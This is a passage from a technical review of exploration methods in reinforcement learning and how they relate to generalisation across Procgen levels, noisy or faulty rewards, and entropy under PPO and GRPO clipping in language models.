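where Q(s, a) is the stored value of move a in square s, t is the number of steps so far, N(s, a) is the number of times the agent has tried that move there, and c sets the strength of the bonus. The best value of c was 45. At that setting, after 10,000 steps, a move tried 100 times has a bonus of 13.7 and one tried 25 times has a bonus of 27.3. Both far exceed the largest reward, so the agent mostly picks whatever it has tried least.

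Each agent had 100 runs of 1,000 episodes. Both quickly learned the best route from the training start. From the new start, the agent with the bonus reliably found the best route, while the agent with random exploration did much worse and its results varied widely.

The difference does not show up in the training task because the best route there uses only the five squares along one edge, so an agent can do well even if its values for the other squares are useless. An agent that explores randomly reaches the far corner only through a long run of chance moves, and the episode ends whenever it happens to reach the goal. When it starts in that corner, it follows values based on very little experience and may go round in circles. If it did so for 250 steps, the limit in training, its return would be −10. With the bonus, the agent keeps going to the parts of the grid it has visited least.

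More randomness did not solve the problem. Jiang and colleagues tried ten values of ε and chose 0.9, which gave the best test results, but the agent still fell far short even when it moved at random nine times out of ten.

A known bound on Q-learning helps to explain why. In this bound, the number of steps needed to get every value right is proportional to 1/μ, where μ is the share of time the agent spends on the least-visited combination of square and move. If the agent visited all combinations equally, μ would be about 1/100 in this grid. If it visits the rarest one once in 10,000 steps, the bound is 100 times as large.

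The learning algorithm also mattered. Sarsa(λ), which updates all the moves of an episode together, did better than Q-learning with the same kind of random exploration, but worse than Q-learning with the exploration bonus. Part of the failure therefore seems to come from Q-learning passing value back one square at a time. A policy-gradient agent with an entropy bonus also ranked between the two Q-learning agents. The ranking was similar in a 7 by 7 grid where wind could blow the agent two squares off course, but only in the test.

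The grid tests a mild form of generalisation, because the agent could visit the test's starting state during training. *Explore-Go* calls such tasks reachable and acknowledges that "generalisation" may be the wrong word for solving them, since an agent that had memorised every reachable state would do equally well. A Procgen level with a new layout is unreachable, so however thoroughly an agent explores its training levels, its network must still respond sensibly to images it has never seen.

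### An exploration bonus from disagreement

Counting visits helps little in Procgen, where an agent rarely sees exactly the same image twice. Jiang and colleagues' method for such games, EDE (Exploration via Distributional Ensemble), instead measures disagreement among several value estimates. It builds on QR-DQN, a version of DQN that predicts a distribution of returns for each action, not only the average. QR-DQN represents this distribution with N quantiles, which divide it into equally likely parts.

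EDE attaches several sets of output layers, called heads, to one shared image-processing network. The heads start with different random weights and train on different batches of stored experience, so their outputs should be similar in familiar situations and differ in unfamiliar ones. The Procgen agents had 5 heads and 200 quantiles.

Let θᵢⱼ be head i's estimate of quantile j for some action, θ̄ⱼ the average of that quantile over the heads, and Q the average of all the estimates. Then

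epistemic variance = (1/NM) Σⱼ Σᵢ (θᵢⱼ − θ̄ⱼ)²

aleatoric variance = (1/N) Σⱼ (θ̄ⱼ − Q)²

The epistemic variance measures how much the heads disagree about the same quantile. The aleatoric variance measures how spread out the returns are in the heads' average prediction.

Suppose there are two heads, each predicting two quantiles of the return. For action X, one head predicts 4 and 8 and the other predicts 6 and 10. The quantile averages are 5 and 9, so Q is 7, the epistemic variance is 1 and the aleatoric variance is 4. For action Y, both heads predict 1 and 13, so Q is also 7, but the epistemic variance is 0 and the aleatoric variance is 36. A bonus for total uncertainty would favour Y, even though the heads' predictions for it are already the same, while a bonus for epistemic uncertainty would favour X, where more experience could bring the predictions together.

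When collecting experience, EDE takes the action with the highest

Q + φ × √(epistemic variance)

and it runs 64 copies of the game in parallel, each with a different φ. The published settings give values from 18 down to 0.5, so some copies continue to explore widely when others mostly use what the agent has learned.

Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty matters in Procgen because similar scenes can lead to different returns in different levels, which also leads value networks to memorise levels. Jiang and colleagues tested this by giving an agent with the same kind of ensemble a bonus for total uncertainty instead. It did significantly worse than the agent with the epistemic bonus, both in training and on held-out levels. Bootstrapped DQN, which had done very well on the exploration problems in Osband and colleagues' suite, scored below plain DQN in Procgen, as did another DQN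 variant with a bonus for total uncertainty.

Using different φ values for different copies helped further, but mixing exploration rates without the epistemic bonus helped less than using the bonus alone. Repeating each random action for several steps, another common way to explore, helped only slightly.

### Where EDE helped and where it failed

On the standard Procgen test, EDE's median score on held-out levels was almost three times that of QR-DQN. Its mean score was about the same as that of IDAAC, Raileanu and Fergus's method. Jiang and colleagues tuned EDE only on bigfish and ran five seeds per game. The table compares EDE with PPO in half of the games.

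| Game | PPO, training | PPO, held-out | EDE, training | EDE, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigfish | 9.2 | 3.7 | 27.5 | 22.1 |
| Dodgeball | 5.3 | 1.6 | 15.9 | 13.3 |
| Starpilot | 29.0 | 24.9 | 46.9 | 49.6 |
| Climber | 6.9 | 5.6 | 10.0 | 5.7 |
| Jumper | 8.3 | 5.9 | 9.0 | 5.7 |
| Heist | 7.1 | 2.5 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| Maze | 9.1 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 3.4 |
| Miner | 11.7 | 8.4 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

EDE beat PPO on held-out levels in 8 of the 16 Procgen games, though by 0.2 or less in two of those 8. Some of the gains could come from learning the training levels better, and Jiang and colleagues accept this as a second explanation. They compared seven earlier algorithms and found that, in many of the games, those with higher training scores also had higher test scores.

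Higher training returns do not fully explain EDE's advantage over PPO on held-out levels. With Keshari's random-play scores as the baseline, PPO kept roughly 34% of its training advantage over random play on held-out levels in bigfish and 23% in dodgeball, while EDE kept about 80% and 83%. In climber, by contrast, EDE's training return was 3.1 points higher than PPO's, but their held-out returns were almost the same.

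In miner and heist, EDE scored below the random floor on held-out levels. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the long-term planning that both games require, as do chaser and maze. EDE's almost greedy action selection during testing may also contribute, since Keshari's greedy PPO agents also fell below random play in both games. Testing EDE with more random action selection would show how much of its failure comes from acting greedily.

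Jiang and colleagues looked for other reasons why value-based methods such as DQN had lagged behind PPO. DQN learned about as fast as PPO when each trained on a single level, so its weakness appeared only when it trained on many levels. Giving the network the identity of the current level did not improve its training score.

The other main test used Crafter, a survival game that generates a new world for each episode. After a million steps, EDE scored 11.7%, compared with 4.3% for Rainbow, an extension of DQN. The two agents differed only in how they explored. EDE also scored slightly higher than DreamerV2 (10.0%), which learns a model of the game, and about the same as an agent with a much larger specialised network (12.1%). Jiang and colleagues point out that Crafter does not separate training worlds from test worlds, so the result shows that exploration helps an agent learn across many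 worlds but does not measure a generalisation gap.

In these experiments, the aleatoric uncertainty came from the variety of levels, not from reward errors. Noisy rewards would add to it, but the experiments don't show whether EDE would classify the added uncertainty as aleatoric.

### Exploring during the test

An agent can also explore after training, when it meets a level it doesn't know how to solve. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) introduced ExpGen, a method for doing this. It builds on Ghosh and colleagues' argument about hidden information in new levels.

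They first showed that ignoring irrelevant details is not enough for an agent to generalise. They hid the walls and the goal in Procgen's maze game, so there were no background colours or other visual details to overfit, and trained an agent with memory on 128 levels. It solved 85% of those levels by bumping into walls to work out which maze it was in and then following a memorised route. On new mazes it did no better than a random policy.

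ExpGen trains one policy only to explore, without the game's own reward. At each step, the policy's reward is the logarithm of the distance between the current image and one of the most similar earlier images in the same episode, so the reward is larger when the policy sees something new. To save computation, ExpGen shrinks both images before comparing them. The policy's memory helps it avoid places it has already visited.

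This exploration policy generalised better than agents trained on the game's reward. After training on 200 levels, its generalisation gap was 1.7% in maze, 8.5% in jumper and 4.3% in miner, while theirs was 38.8%, 27.5% and 13.1%. Zisselman and colleagues suggest that exploring is harder to memorise because it is more varied than going to a particular goal. They also argue that a policy trained without the game's reward contains no information about that reward. If so, the exploration policy could not have memorised false rewards either, but this argument applies only to that policy.

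ExpGen also trains ten ordinary policies on the game's reward. During testing, the agent takes an action if enough of them agree on it. Otherwise, the exploration policy takes over for a random number of steps, which keeps the agent from moving back and forth between two places. The table gives average returns on held-out levels over 10 runs, with the ten policies trained using either PPO or IDAAC.

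| Game | PPO | ExpGen with PPO | IDAAC | ExpGen with IDAAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.6 | 8.3 | 5.6 | 7.8 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 7.4 | 3.5 | 7.2 |
| Jumper | 5.8 | 6.7 | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| Bigfish | 2.9 | 6.0 | 18.5 | 18.5 |
| Starpilot | 24.9 | 31.0 | 37.0 | 39.8 |
| Miner | 7.8 | 8.0 | 9.5 | 9.8 |
| Leaper | 4.9 | 4.0 | 7.7 | 7.6 |
| Plunder | 7.8 | 5.5 | 23.3 | 23.6 |

ExpGen's most impressive result was in heist, where it completed about 74% of held-out levels. PPO completed 24%, fewer than random play did in Keshari's tests. ExpGen improved on PPO in bigfish and starpilot, but IDAAC alone did better, and adding ExpGen to IDAAC changed little. ExpGen combined with PPO scored lower than PPO alone in plunder and leaper, although the leaper results varied too much between runs for the drop there to mean much.

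Some of the improvement may come from combining ten policies, since a vote can correct the mistakes of individual policies. Ghosh and colleagues' method, LEEP, provides a partial check because it also trains an ensemble, but its actions become more random when the members disagree. LEEP scored 6.6 in maze and 4.5 in heist, well below ExpGen, so purposeful exploration probably also helps, although the two methods train their ensembles differently.

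Training one policy on a weighted sum of the game's reward and the exploration reward also did worse than ExpGen in maze, though the best weighting still beat PPO.

EDE and ExpGen did well in different games. In heist, EDE scored 1.5 and ExpGen scored 7.4. In dodgeball, which Zisselman and colleagues describe as a game where all the methods they know of perform poorly, ExpGen with PPO scored only 2.9, but EDE scored 13.3. This suggests that exploring in training and exploring in the test solve different problems. EDE's exploration changes what the agent learns, whereas ExpGen helps an agent with limited knowledge reach a situation it can handle.

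ExpGen's main experiments used the ordinary game rewards, so they don't show how the ensemble would cope with errors in the reward. If all ten policies learned the same wrong value for an object, they would agree on the wrong action and the agent would not explore. Exploring during use can also be dangerous outside a game, as Zisselman and colleagues acknowledge, because a single wrong action may do serious harm.

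### Exploring before each training episode

Explore-Go uses exploration to give the agent more varied starting points. At the beginning of each training episode, an exploration policy that ignores the game's reward acts for a random number of steps, up to K. The main agent then takes over and learns only from the steps that follow. This makes the method suitable for PPO, which needs data from its current policy, whereas EDE relies on stored experience.

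*Explore-Go* uses a small example to show how visiting more of the training levels could help in unreachable ones. The example is a cross-shaped grid with the goal in the centre and four training levels. In each level, the agent starts at the end of a different arm and the background has a different colour. The best action is always to move straight to the centre, so each colour goes with one direction. A network can solve all four levels by learning which way to move for each colour, while ignoring the agent's position.

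If the agent moves to the other arms first, it sees each colour with all four directions, so colour no longer predicts the best action, but position does. Across 100 seeds, ordinary PPO solved the training levels but did not consistently solve levels with a new background colour. PPO with Explore-Go learned more slowly, reached a similar training score and did significantly better on the new colour.

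The results on Procgen were much weaker. Over five seeds per game, PPO with Explore-Go showed no significant difference from PPO in 11 of the 16 games. It was perhaps better in bigfish, plunder and starpilot and perhaps worse in chaser and ninja. According to *Explore-Go*, the likely explanation is that the method's exploration policy did not explore very well. In the three games with possible gains, other objects move by themselves, so the scene changes even if the agent hardly explores. The method also gave up a lot of data, because with K set to 200 the main agent could lose an average of 100 steps per episode.

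### Coverage of states and accuracy of values

The results from the grid, EDE and Explore-Go all suggest the same explanation, that agents generalise better when their training covers more of the possible states. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024), a revised version of the Explore-Go paper, found that coverage alone is not enough.

Weltevrede and colleagues used Four Rooms, a grid of four connected rooms where the goal, the doorways and the agent's starting position vary between levels. Agents trained on 200 levels and were then tested on 200 others that they could not have reached during training. The environment is small enough to calculate the correct value of every state, so the researchers could measure how much of the training levels an agent had explored and how accurate its value estimates were.

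Adding a small share of random moves to DQN's stored experience slightly improved its performance on new levels, but it also made its value estimates less accurate because of bootstrapping. If the agent enters a side room and leaves at once, the target for the step into the room depends on the estimated value of the best move inside it, which the agent may never have tried. Explore-Go avoids much of this error because the main agent must reach the goal from the side room and learns from the whole route.

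The most informative comparison was between Explore-Go and an agent using the part of EDE that gives each copy of the game a different amount of exploration. Over 20 seeds, the EDE-based agent explored more combinations of states and actions than the Explore-Go agent, but its value estimates were less accurate and it did worse on new levels. Raising DQN's exploration weight from 0.01 to 0.5 also made it explore more combinations, but its value estimates did not become more accurate and it generalised less well than Explore-Go.

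Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that these results do not fully isolate the trade-off between coverage and accuracy, because Explore-Go differs from the other methods in both. The comparison also left out EDE's ensemble and epistemic bonus, so it does not show that Explore-Go is better than the complete EDE method. Explore-Go improved results on simulated robots and in a game with a first-person view, but most of these tasks involve reaching a particular place or position. The weak Procgen results suggest that the benefit may be smaller in other kinds of task.

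If inaccurate targets cancel part of the benefit of exploration, reward errors might too, because they also make targets inaccurate. An agent that explored widely under a faulty reward would learn wrong values for more states. None of these experiments tests this, since every error in the values came from the learning process.

### Larger networks and other rival explanations

Some of Procgen's generalisation gap may have little to do with exploration. In *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*, Jesson and Jiang (2024) kept the training algorithm the same and changed mainly the network. Their base algorithm, VSOP, explores using dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network so that the policy varies from moment to moment.

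The first change gave the network the last 8 frames instead of one and processed them with three-dimensional filters, which can detect movement over time. A larger version used 16 frames and twice as many filters per layer. Across all 16 games, with five seeds each, the mean normalised score on held-out levels rose from 0.42 for the original network to 0.64 for the larger version, and the median rose from 0.44 to 0.75. Plunder was the only game in which the new networks did worse than the original.

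These gains show that an agent's scores can rise greatly without a new exploration method, so comparing two agents with different networks provides little evidence about exploration. The gains do not undermine the evidence for EDE, which used a standard network for Procgen.

PPO, by contrast, improved little with 8 frames and three-dimensional filters, and got worse in some games. Jesson and Jiang suspect that PPO does not collect enough new information for a more powerful network to use, and that such a network may instead memorise repeated experience. If so, better exploration and a more powerful architecture would complement each other.

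The evidence that exploration improves performance on unseen levels is thin, because VSOP and PPO differ in much more than exploration. They use different update rules, and PPO's entropy bonus was 1,000 times as large as VSOP's. Jesson and Jiang did not try the larger network with PPO. They also changed the batch size and learning rate for the larger version of VSOP, and did not test the numbers of frames and filters separately.

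Dropout raises a further problem because it is also a standard way to prevent overfitting in networks that do not explore. An agent with random noise in its network may generalise better because it collects different data or because the noise stops it from relying on fine details. *Regularized Parameter Uncertainty for Improving Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* by Moure, Cheng and colleagues gives some evidence for the second explanation.

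They trained PPO agents on four control tasks and tested them with altered physics, such as a longer pole, heavier parts or different friction. Their method draws every weight in the policy network from a probability distribution at each step and penalises weights whose noise becomes too small relative to their average size. The table gives average scores over the altered versions of each task. It also includes weight decay, which penalises large weights, because weight decay adds no randomness to the agent's actions.

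| Method | Cart-pole | Acrobot | Quadruped | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 530 | 161 | 671 | 213 |
| Entropy bonus | 662 | 145 | 540 | 301 |
| Weight decay | 643 | 214 | 702 | 211 |
| Regulated noise in the weights | 670 | 422 | 750 | 311 |

The entropy bonus helped in two tasks, clearly hurt in quadruped, and made no reliable difference in acrobot. Weight decay improved three of the four scores, so an agent can become more robust to changed physics without any extra exploration. Regulated noise scored best in all four tasks, and using each weight's average instead of a random draw gave similar scores. These tests changed the physics of a task, not its reward or layout, so the results may not carry over to Procgen levels.

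Training a second, noise-free network on an exploring agent's experience could separate the effect of varied data from the effect of noise in the network. If the second network did as well as the exploring agent on held-out levels, the varied data would be the likely cause of the improvement. If it did no better than an ordinary agent, the noise would be a more plausible explanation. The second network would need a training method designed for stored experience, because it could not correct its mistakes by trying out its own actions.

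## Exploration when the reward is noisy

Exploration gives an agent more samples of each reward, but it can lead the agent to errors in the reward that it would otherwise not have encountered. Many exploration methods also add a bonus to the reward, which can itself be misleading. Nearly all the experiments on these effects test agents on the tasks they trained on, so they provide little evidence about performance on held-out levels.

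### What extra visits can correct

Suppose every maze has ten routes. Route A has a true reward of 1.0 and the other nine have 0.8. An agent treats each maze separately, tries some of the routes, and then sticks to the one with the highest average observed reward. A cautious agent tries two random routes, while an exploring agent tries all ten. The table shows the average true reward each agent gets after choosing a route, when the noise in observed rewards has a standard deviation of 1.

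| Error in the reward | Cautious agent | Exploring agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Fresh noise, 100 runs per route | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Fresh noise, 1,000 runs per route | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Fixed noise, any number of runs | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| No noise, but 0.3 too much on one poor route | 0.84 | 0.80 |

Noise that is redrawn on each run averages out. After 100 runs along each route, the average errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the exploring agent picks route A in 67% of mazes. After 1,000 runs, it almost always picks route A.

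With fixed noise, the exploring agent picks A in only 13% of mazes, however often it repeats each route. Its reward sensitivity is 0.17, compared with 0.02 for the cautious agent, because exploration had improved its performance and noise could therefore lower it further. It still does no worse than the cautious agent with fixed noise, but it does worse under the systematic error, because an agent that tries every route always finds the overrated one. As in the two-route example, only readings from more mazes would reduce the fixed noise.

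The way an agent spreads its visits also affects how reliably it ranks its options. Suppose it makes 1,000 runs across two routes, with fresh noise on each run. If it makes 950 runs along one route and 50 along the other, it has about an 8% chance of ranking them wrongly. With 500 runs along each, the chance is below 0.1%.

### The noisy TV

Many exploration methods train the agent on

task reward + β × bonus

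where β sets the weight of the bonus. A common bonus is the error of a network that predicts the next observation. In an ordinary corridor this error shrinks as the network learns, and the agent moves on. In front of a television showing random static, the error never shrinks, so the agent may stay there. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, distinguish a television that is already on from one that the agent switches on by its own action.

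If a light in the maze is on (1) or off (0) at random, the best prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 at every step. With β = 1 and the usual penalty of 0.01 per step, watching the light earns 0.24 a step. Four steps of watching earn 0.96, which is more than the 0.90 earned by walking to the exit in ten steps.

The light does not affect the task reward, which is correct throughout, but the exploration bonus turns fresh noise in the observations into a systematic error in the reward the agent trains on. The error is always positive and always in the same place, so more visits do not remove it.

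### Rewarding progress instead of surprise

One remedy is to estimate the aleatoric uncertainty and subtract it. The Aleatoric Mapping Agent (AMA) predicts the variance of each observation as well as its value. Once it learns that the light has a variance of 0.25, the bonus there falls to zero. Another remedy is to reward disagreement among several predictors, much as EDE does with value estimates. This bonus also falls to zero once all the predictors predict 0.5.

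Hou and colleagues reward learning progress. In their method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), the bonus is

expected log error before the last update − log error now

The bonus is the log of the prediction error before an update divided by the error after it. In a corridor, an update that halves the error gives a bonus of log 2, or about 0.69. At the light, the error is 0.25 both before and after the update, so the bonus is zero. A second network estimates the error before the update.

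Hou and colleagues prove that, if the noise is independent and Gaussian, this bonus is at least a constant multiple of the information gained about the predictor's parameters. Under a further condition, it is zero only when the predictor has learned nothing. This lower bound does not guarantee that a larger bonus means more learning, although they describe the bonus as a monotone indicator of information gain.

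The simplest test used images of digits. One image always led to itself, and another led to a random digit. Under LPM, the bonus for both transitions fell to about zero within 150 steps. AMA took about 400 steps and gave the random transition a larger bonus in the meantime. EDT, which rewards distance from earlier states in the episode, gave the random transition a larger bonus throughout.

Agents then explored a three-room maze with 2,176 positions and no task reward. LPM agents visited more positions than those using any other method in both noisy versions, reaching 1,434 when one wall showed random pixels and 1,340 when standing idle produced a random photograph. Without noise, EDT agents visited the most positions, 1,276, slightly ahead of LPM agents.

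The third test used MountainCar-Continuous, in which the agent pushes a car left or right in a valley. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers. The table gives the share of the car's possible states that each method visited, averaged over five seeds, for six of the seven methods.

| Method | What earns the bonus | Without noise | With noise |
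|---|---|---|---|
| LPM | Fall in prediction error | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Ensemble | Disagreement between predictors | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| EDT | Distance from earlier states | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| RND | Error in predicting a fixed random network | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| AMA | Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| IDF | Prediction error for features the agent controls | 90.9% | 12.8% |

LPM lost the least coverage, but three of these methods explored more than LPM when there was no noise. LPM's 6-point lead over the ensemble in the noisy version is well within the variation between runs, as its standard deviation there was 14.6 points. AMA lost 60% of its coverage even though it is designed to remove aleatoric uncertainty.

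Only the Atari experiments also measured task reward. Idle actions again produced random photographs. With this noise, LPM's score fell by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in UpNDown, and rose by 0.3% in Ms. Pac-Man. EME, another method that rewards distance between states, had the best Space Invaders score without noise but lost all of it with noise. The game's own reward was accurate in every case, so the noise lowered scores through its effect on the exploration bonus.

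*DEIR* (Wan, Tang and colleagues, 2023) reduces the bonus for novelty that does not depend on the agent's action. Wan and colleagues tested it in MiniGrid, a set of grid worlds whose layouts vary between episodes, and added Gaussian noise to every part of every observation so that each one looked new. DEIR lost at most 25% of its return, while the other exploration methods lost nearly all of theirs in three quarters of the noisy tasks. They also ran DEIR on four Procgen games, where it matched or beat the other methods. Those runs had no added noise, and they do not measure a generalisation gap because the training levels were drawn from the full range.

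### A bonus that changes during training

Even without a noisy TV, an exploration bonus changes during training. A common version is 1/√N for the Nth visit to a state, which gives 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. A policy trained on the total reward has to keep adjusting as the bonus shrinks.

Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2022), in *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*, found that agents trained with an exploration bonus were highly sensitive to the size of the bonus and how fast it faded. If the bonus was too small, the agents explored too little, and if it was too large, it outweighed the task reward. To fix this, they train two policies. One collects experience and learns from the task reward plus the bonus. The other learns from the same experience using only the task reward, and is the one evaluated.

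They varied the weight of the bonus from 0.01 to 100 in two environments. In a 10-step deep sea, two of the three decoupled agents came close to the best return at almost every weight, while the ordinary agents were more sensitive, especially to large weights. The other environment was a hallway where the agent had to stop at a goal in the middle to keep earning reward, although the bonus encouraged it to walk on. No agent learned much in the hallway when the weight was very large or very small, and decoupling helped only slightly.

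The scores were also mixed at a fixed weight of 1. The table compares A2C with and without decoupling, using the visit-count bonus. Each score is an average over five seeds and all of training, so it also reflects learning speed.

| Environment | One policy | Two policies |
|---|---|---|
| Deep sea, 14 steps | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| Deep sea, 20 steps | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Hallway, goal 20 squares away, 20 more beyond it | 0.55 | 0.70 |
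| Hallway, goal 30 squares away at the far end | −0.33 | 0.55 |

Part of the difficulty is that the second policy learns from actions it did not choose. Returns sometimes dropped when the two policies diverged, and penalising the divergence made returns steadier.

Decoupling keeps changes in the bonus out of the final policy's training target, but the final policy still learns from any errors in the task reward. Schäfer and colleagues did not disturb the task reward or test on held-out levels. If the exploring policy got stuck at a noisy TV, it would collect little useful experience for the final policy to learn from.

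### Adding noise on purpose

Some researchers add noise to the reward to increase exploration. *Adaptive Symmetric Reward Noising for Reinforcement Learning* (Vivanti, Sohlberg-Baris and colleagues, 2019) addresses a problem that arises when some actions have much noisier rewards than others. In its example, the left arm of a slot machine always pays 0, while the right arm pays 1 on average with a standard deviation of 2.5.

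Suppose the agent keeps a running estimate for the right arm and moves it 5% of the way towards each new reward. The estimate varies around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.4, so a run of low rewards eventually takes it below 0. The agent then switches to the left arm and never corrects the mistake, because it gets no more rewards from the right arm. It would correct an estimate that was too high, because it would keep choosing that arm.

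In the simulation, 100 agents started with accurate values and explored less over time. All of them ended up on the left arm. The published update rule does not quite explain this result, because it also counts future rewards, which should keep the right arm's value near 20 and bring back any agent that strays to the left arm. The simulation may have used a simpler rule.

The proposed fix adds zero-mean noise where rewards are steady. If S is the standard deviation of rewards in one group of experiences and S_max is the largest in any group, the added noise has standard deviation

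√(S_max² − S²)

The left arm's rewards then vary as much as the right arm's, so an agent stuck on the left will eventually get low rewards there too by chance and try the right arm again. With this change, most of the 100 agents chose the right arm.

Vivanti and colleagues also trained a DQN agent to drive a simulated car through a suburb. Adaptive noise lengthened its drives, whereas noise of the same size everywhere, with a standard deviation of 0.1, shortened them. The evidence is weak because they appear to have compared single training runs, and they scored each run by its longest drive in the last 20 games, which favours erratic agents.

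*Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation* uses a simpler scheme that applies the same noise for every state and steadily reduces its strength to zero. Reducing the noise over the first 30% of training worked well in all the paper's tasks. The paper argues that noisy targets push the network's outputs in random directions, so the agent passes through a wider variety of policies. It proves that one training step on noisy targets increases the variance of the outputs across states without changing their average.

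It then concludes that the agent's paths through the environment must also vary more, which does not follow. If two actions have equal values, a policy that weights actions by the exponential of their value takes each half the time. If one value rises by 1, the policy takes that action 73% of the time, so its choices become less random. Any gain in variety would have to come from the preferred action changing between updates.

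The experiments tested PPO and SAC on nine simulated robot tasks, each with a dense reward for progress and a sparse reward only for success. SAC learns from stored experience and already uses an entropy bonus. Added noise improved both algorithms in all the tasks. The table shows average returns for some of the tasks, with RND for comparison.

| Task | SAC | SAC with noise | PPO | PPO with noise | RND |
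|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block, sparse | 0.0 | 75.6 | 0.0 | 40.3 | 41.3 |
| Turn a pen, sparse | 0.0 | 44.4 | 0.1 | 47.0 | 45.5 |
| Push a block, dense | 13.4 | 18.1 | 12.4 | 17.4 | 19.1 |
| Turn a pen, dense | 99.8 | 123.8 | 114.5 | 130.1 | 133.5 |

The gains were largest with sparse rewards, where the ordinary agents learned almost nothing. Exploration bonuses usually worked faster than random noise but ended at similar levels. Many of the published standard deviations are exactly 0.00, which is implausible for five separate training runs, so the smaller differences are hard to judge.

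In an earlier experiment with less encouraging results, Aenugu (2020), in *Perturbation-based exploration methods in deep reinforcement learning*, tested whether curiosity bonuses help partly just by disturbing the reward. Aenugu gave PPO agents small random bonuses on about half of their steps in Atari games. These agents beat ordinary PPO in 23 of 47 games, which is what one would expect if the bonuses made no difference on average. Some games improved a great deal, but the bonuses were never negative, so they may have helped by rewarding the agent for staying alive longer.

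### Why added noise can help when natural noise harms

Unlike noise from a faulty sensor, added noise is under the designer's control. The designer can give it a mean of zero and make it independent of what the agent does, so the best policy stays the same. The designer can also choose its strength and remove it. In the robot tasks, an agent whose noise faded over the first 30% of training had the remaining 70% to learn from accurate rewards. By contrast, the Breakout agents of Romoff and colleagues, whose scores collapsed, had noise at every step of training.

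Noise also helps only if the agent would otherwise explore too little. If it already explores enough, noise only adds variance. In a version of the car task that penalised force, ordinary SAC learned to avoid the penalty by not moving, and adding noise got it to move. Differences in exploration could explain why Wang and colleagues saw noise help in some cases and not in others, though they did not measure exploration.

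The PPO version adds newly drawn noise at every step, but the SAC version stores each draw with the experience and reuses it whenever the agent trains on that experience. A network could in principle memorise the stored noise, but the noise shrinks to zero, and a new visit to the same state brings a new draw.

None of these experiments tested whether agents trained with added noise cope better with natural noise. If the two kinds of noise are independent, their variances add, so natural noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 give a total standard deviation of 0.5. An agent with an unreliable sensor might therefore do better with a form of exploration that doesn't change the reward.

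### Random rewards and clipping in language models

Noise in the reward can reduce exploration in language models. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, traced this to clipping, the rule in PPO and GRPO that limits the size of updates. With the usual setting, an update stops raising the probability of a token (a word or part of a word) once it is 20% above its old value, and stops lowering it once it is 20% below.

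These limits affect rare tokens most. A token with a probability of 0.95 can never rise by 20%, but one at 0.01 reaches the upper limit at 0.012. By holding back rare tokens, the upper limit makes the model's choices less varied. The lower limit keeps choices varied because it stops rare tokens from being pushed down further. Park and colleagues proved both effects for a simplified model in which one token has nearly all the probability. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a single token had at least 90% of the probability at 78% of positions before training and at 92% of positions after 360 steps.

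Random rewards isolate the effect of clipping, because without clipping they would not change entropy on average. When Park and colleagues trained models on random rewards with both clipping limits at 20%, the upper limit had the stronger effect and entropy fell. Random rewards can therefore make a model explore less. The same effect may have contributed to the lower entropy of Zhu and Kang's model trained on wrong answers, although rewards based on wrong answers are not random.

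Park and colleagues also suggest that falling entropy may be the main cause of the surprising gains from random rewards. It cannot be the whole explanation, because entropy fell in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models, while Shao and colleagues found clear gains mainly in Qwen.

The only results on held-out questions come from training with correct rewards. Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct three times with each setting and tested it on four sets of maths problems.

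| Clipping | Average accuracy | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits | 38.0% | 53.5% |
| No upper limit | 38.2% | 58.5% |
| No lower limit | 35.6% | 50.2% |

Removing the upper limit helped the model solve more questions in 32 attempts but barely changed its accuracy on a single attempt. This supports a link between exploration and variety on new questions, but not between exploration and sensitivity to grading errors. With an unreliable grader, more varied answers could help the model find right answers it would otherwise abandon, but could also make it more likely to give a wrong answer that matches a faulty key.

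*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and others, 2026), which Park and colleagues cite, considers clipping, entropy and spurious rewards together. An experiment that varied both the clipping limits and the rate of grading error would test whether exploration makes language models less sensitive to reward fluctuations.
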